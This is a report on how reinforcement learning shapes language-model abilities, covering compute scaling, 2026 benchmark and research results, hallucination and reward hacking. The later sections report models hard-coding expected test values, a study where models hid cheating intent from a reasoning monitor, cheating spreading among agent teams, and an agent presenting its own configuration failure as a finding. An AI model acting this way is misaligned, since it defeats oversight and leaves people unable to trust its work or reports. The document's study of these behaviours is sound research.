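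Ord also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain than the comparison of the two charts, because it also relies on a rough conversion between pretraining and inference that comes partly from experiments with board games.

Users may also have to pay more for each answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumes was its starting point. He split each gain into the part that appears at equal response length and the part due to longer responses.

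| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Practice AIME exam | 4 points | 45 points |

Ord says the model learned to make good use of longer responses through reinforcement learning, so the last column doesn't measure what it could have gained without that training. The split separates gains the developer pays for once, in training, from gains that must be paid for with every longer response.

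### Little information from long attempts

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a reason for the poor returns. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, reaching that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. An attempt that takes 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most one bit, and long software tasks may provide less than one bit per million tokens. Ord estimates that each token in pretraining provides about three bits, even late in the process.

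These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and some bits matter more than others. Ord notes that learning whether a solution works may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Scores for partial success could also provide more information. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep ability in the subjects a developer trains on, but less of the breadth that came from pretraining. The transfer trials support this more for logic puzzles than for programming, which improved after training on mathematics alone.

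### Epoch AI's reply and the 2026 models

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's original charts have no numbers on their compute axes and the slopes depend on a few points.

Epoch AI also argues that training methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It cites Khatri and colleagues' comparison, in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. A method that doubled the slope of OpenAI's training line would reduce the estimated 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. However, Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, and ScaleRL's curve flattens too, so the advantage may not last at larger scales.

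A further objection is that training makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, so gains on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the newly possible tasks often need long responses, but expects their cost to fall quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

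Reports on 2026 models give each side some support. Microsoft AI's growing limit on response length fits Ord's view that gains come with longer reasoning, which uses more compute. But Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its responses again. Training can therefore reduce the compute used per answer as well as increase it.

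Neither report settles whether reinforcement learning has become too expensive to scale. Both describe steady gains, and models released later in 2026 can do much more than o3 could, but those models also benefited from new pretraining, better methods and longer responses. To test Ord's forecast, a developer would have to publish how much compute it spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning, and how accuracy at a fixed response length changed as reinforcement learning compute increased.

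## Evidence from frontier AI systems in use

The models on sale in late 2026 have had far more training of every kind than those in the controlled trials. They therefore show what the whole approach can achieve, but they are much weaker evidence about which part of the training produced their abilities.

Frontier AI systems have produced their most striking results in mathematics, physics calculations and programming, where a program can check the work. They have also improved at work that people must judge, but even the best systems usually fall short of professional standards there.

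### Results that a program can check

*The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, describes 372 mathematical results from OpenAI's models that the company released on October 6, 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that researchers had seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

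Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so right answers reached by wrong reasoning don't pass. Nobody had proved these statements before, so the models can't have memorized the proofs. But the proofs don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability to find them. To test that, researchers would have to sample the base models behind these systems, which outsiders can't do.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished physics research problems that require calculation and have answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. With web search and code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Each model had only one run, so the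 difference in their scores could be chance.

Converting a program to another programming language also suits automatic checks, because the new program's behavior can be compared with the old one's. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes converting about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer drove most of that work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000.

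Models don't necessarily improve equally across tasks whose results can be checked. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### Work that people must judge

Some questions have a definite answer that is hard to check. Toner gives an example in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*: whether a chemical reaction will make a certain substance, which takes an experiment to check. Protein design has the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a Nature report. Specialized biology models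 helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results aren't due to the language model alone.

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models in October met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to human work, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the result of every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

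Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the 65% figure leaves out one success. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two new ones, and found that none met the standard for employees.

Models score lower on GDPx, a test of 206 difficult tasks from 11 professional fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 19.3%. Law and finance were extremely difficult, partly because the test gives no credit in those fields for partly correct work. But Kan and colleagues describe Astra as bad at software engineering too, where work is often easy to check. The test's designers chose hard tasks in every field, so a low score in law doesn't show that models have improved less at law than at programming.

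Choosing a worthwhile problem may be harder for models than solving one. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked for new physics problems dwell on details people find uninteresting and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. The researchers present this as their experience, not a measurement.

Evidence about writing is also mostly impressions. Lean verified the Unique Games proof, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She was reacting on the night the paper was released, but her response shows that a verified proof can still be poorly explained. Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), says testers found that its latest models communicate more clearly than earlier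 ones.

### Anthropic and Ord on uneven progress

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that progress extends well beyond easily checked tasks, because every capability Anthropic could measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Toby Ord replied that month that progress is less uniform, because AI improves less on tasks without a check.

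The table shows how scores on several tests have changed. The success rates by type of coding task come from Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, and the September figures are as given in *RSI Is the New AGI*. The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports how often evaluators judged an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

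| Work | Judge | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI training code faster | Program | 3 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
| Trivial coding tasks | Claude | Below 80% (September 2025) | About 90% (May 2026) |
| Substantial coding tasks | Claude | Below 40% (September 2025) | Above 80% (May 2026) |
| Open-ended coding problems | Claude | Below 20% (September 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
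| Choosing a better next research step than a person did | Claude | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Freelance projects | People | 2.5% (at the test's release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Among the coding tasks, performance improved most on open-ended problems. The smaller room for improvement on trivial tasks doesn't explain the difference, because a rise from 20% to 76% multiplies the odds of success by about 13, while a rise from 80% to 90% multiplies them by only 2.25.

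However, Anthropic calls a problem open-ended when it has no clear specification, even if its solution is easy to check. In one example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody could have specified the answer in advance, but it was easy to test once Claude found it. These figures are therefore weak evidence for or against Ord's objection. Claude also judged the sessions, and employees may have given it different problems as it improved.

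Choosing the next research step is closer to judgment, but Anthropic tested 129 moments, so the 13-point rise is only about twice its sampling error. Anthropic also chose moments when the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, so a score of 64% doesn't mean Claude usually has better judgment than researchers.

The freelance projects are the best evidence of improvement on tasks that have no automatic check, since people judged the results. But the newer models also used better agent software, and they still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects.

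Together, these results count against the idea that models improve only where a program can check their work. They don't refute Ord's more modest claim that models improve less elsewhere. Comparing the rates fairly would require tracking progress on tasks that start out equally hard but differ in how easily they can be checked. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could give a model that kind of judgment.

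### Tasks that are cheap to repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be checkable and also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point. Programming tasks meet this condition because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same software. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy listed similar conditions: a task must be resettable, efficient to attempt many times, and possible to reward automatically.

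Patel's main example is computer use, such as ordering a product or filing taxes on a website. Success is easy to check, but progress had been slower than in mathematics or programming. A developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Copies of popular websites would solve the problem, but people had to build them by hand.

Starting a company or winning an election is much harder to practice. Current models need many attempts to learn from a reward, but these results may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same year with one decision changed. Ord's calculation for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, also suggests that models need many attempts.

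The argument about business and politics is convincing, but computer use is an imperfect example. Patel notes that models also see less good visual data in pretraining and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, either of which could have slowed progress. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. Patel expected rapid improvement once models could build realistic copies of websites themselves. It would help to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on such copies.

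Patel proposes that models learn from the work they do for users. After a model had worked on a project for a week, the user would give it a thumbs up or down, and training would build the lessons of a successful week into the model's weights. This would bring back human feedback as the signal for what to learn on tasks that are expensive for models to practice in training.

### The case for broad transfer

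The leading laboratories are betting that this limit will matter less as training grows. As Patel describes it, they expect a model that practices millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings to learn to handle unfamiliar work too. It would make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity, and learn what it needs to know about a new job from its instructions and early mistakes.

Training in one subject could plausibly improve reasoning in others because some habits carry over. Toner points out that noticing mistakes, backtracking and breaking a problem into parts are useful in almost any subject, and that reasoning models seem to have learned these habits largely from mathematics and code. The controlled transfer trials found some gains of this kind, especially from mathematics to programming.

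The same general models also do well in very different fields. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, do online research and draft email. Its GPT-6.2 models, which designed the proteins, are also general-purpose. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a system that OpenAI called a "general-purpose reasoning model" solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

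Anthropic's best example is a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers could be closed. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

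Anthropic also argues that judgment may improve the way other soft skills have. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles, then became good at both. Even if judgment never improves, Anthropic expects AI to speed up research, because most progress comes from small steps that models can already take.

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, came to a similar view after trying Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he credits the model with creativity and judgment and calls it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, though with important gaps.

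This is good evidence that current models have broad abilities, but it doesn't show that those abilities came from practice on checkable tasks. A model may have learned to write good email from pretraining, preference rewards, rubrics or direct practice. Similarly, OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on purpose-made browsing tasks to train Deep Research, an early online research tool whose abilities had looked like transfer from mathematics and code.

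### Confident mistakes

Some early reasoning models made up more facts than the models they replaced. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) gives results on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones. The company said it needed more research to understand the cause.

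An ordinary answer check could encourage guessing. With a 0-or-1 reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers can change this by deducting points for wrong answers. With a one-point deduction, guessing earns more on average than admitting ignorance only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. A reward model can also encourage guessing if people prefer confident responses, so the problem isn't specific to verifiable rewards.

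Results from later models suggest that longer reasoning doesn't have to increase fabrication. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reported that the model's reasoning version gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 did. That test used typical ChatGPT requests with web browsing, so its figures aren't comparable with those from PersonQA. By November 2026, Mollick thought that the remaining gaps in the best models were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

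### Cheating on the check

A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the work. In an interview with Patel, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed why a correct answer or a passed test makes a cleaner reward than human judgment, which tends to favor longer responses. But models sometimes work out what value a test expects and write it directly into the program.

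Penalizing a model for signs of cheating in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for such signs, and the reward included the monitor's verdict. Under strong optimization, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, as Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

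Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Most of the increase came from a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not see it.

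The cheating rate then depended on what agents saw in the team's shared record. Agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat was a weak remedy. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. The record showed them a method that worked, while every honest solution had failed the faulty test.

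Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

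The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments don't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. But rejection fine-tuning trains a model on whatever output passed the check, so a developer who used such a team's accepted work for it would be teaching the next model to cheat.

### What changed besides the reward

Among released models, GPT-4o and o1 offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, repeats a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that the two share a base model. If so, o1's much higher AIME score came from later training and longer responses. But the claim is secondhand, and even if it is true, the models' training may have differed in more than the reward.

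Later models differ in more ways. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew says the most interesting difference between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model from its new Stargate computing project and had a "lightly looped" architecture, which runs text through some of the same layers more than once.

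Pretraining probably contributed much to the physics results. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, although many required detailed formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized much of the research literature.

Models also use more computation per answer. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, according to figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis quoted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). It produced almost four times as many tokens as the median system.

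Teams of agents also multiply the number of attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, using about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). With a reliable proof checker, only one attempt has to succeed, so such a proof is more like a pass@k result than a pass@1 result and doesn't measure how reliable a single attempt is.

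Developers have also put more effort into the subjects that improved most. Toner notes that programming is profitable and that AI companies have many employees who understand it. The gap between programming and law may therefore come partly from better data and more attention, and not only from programming being easier to check.

Companies rarely disclose enough to separate these causes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has no section on training. The reports from Meta and Microsoft AI give more detail about their reinforcement learning, including its effect on accuracy as training continued. DeepSeek-AI went further with R1-Zero by publishing a named base model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. The same comparison for a leading 2026 model, with equal limits on tools and response length, would be better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning than another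 benchmark record.
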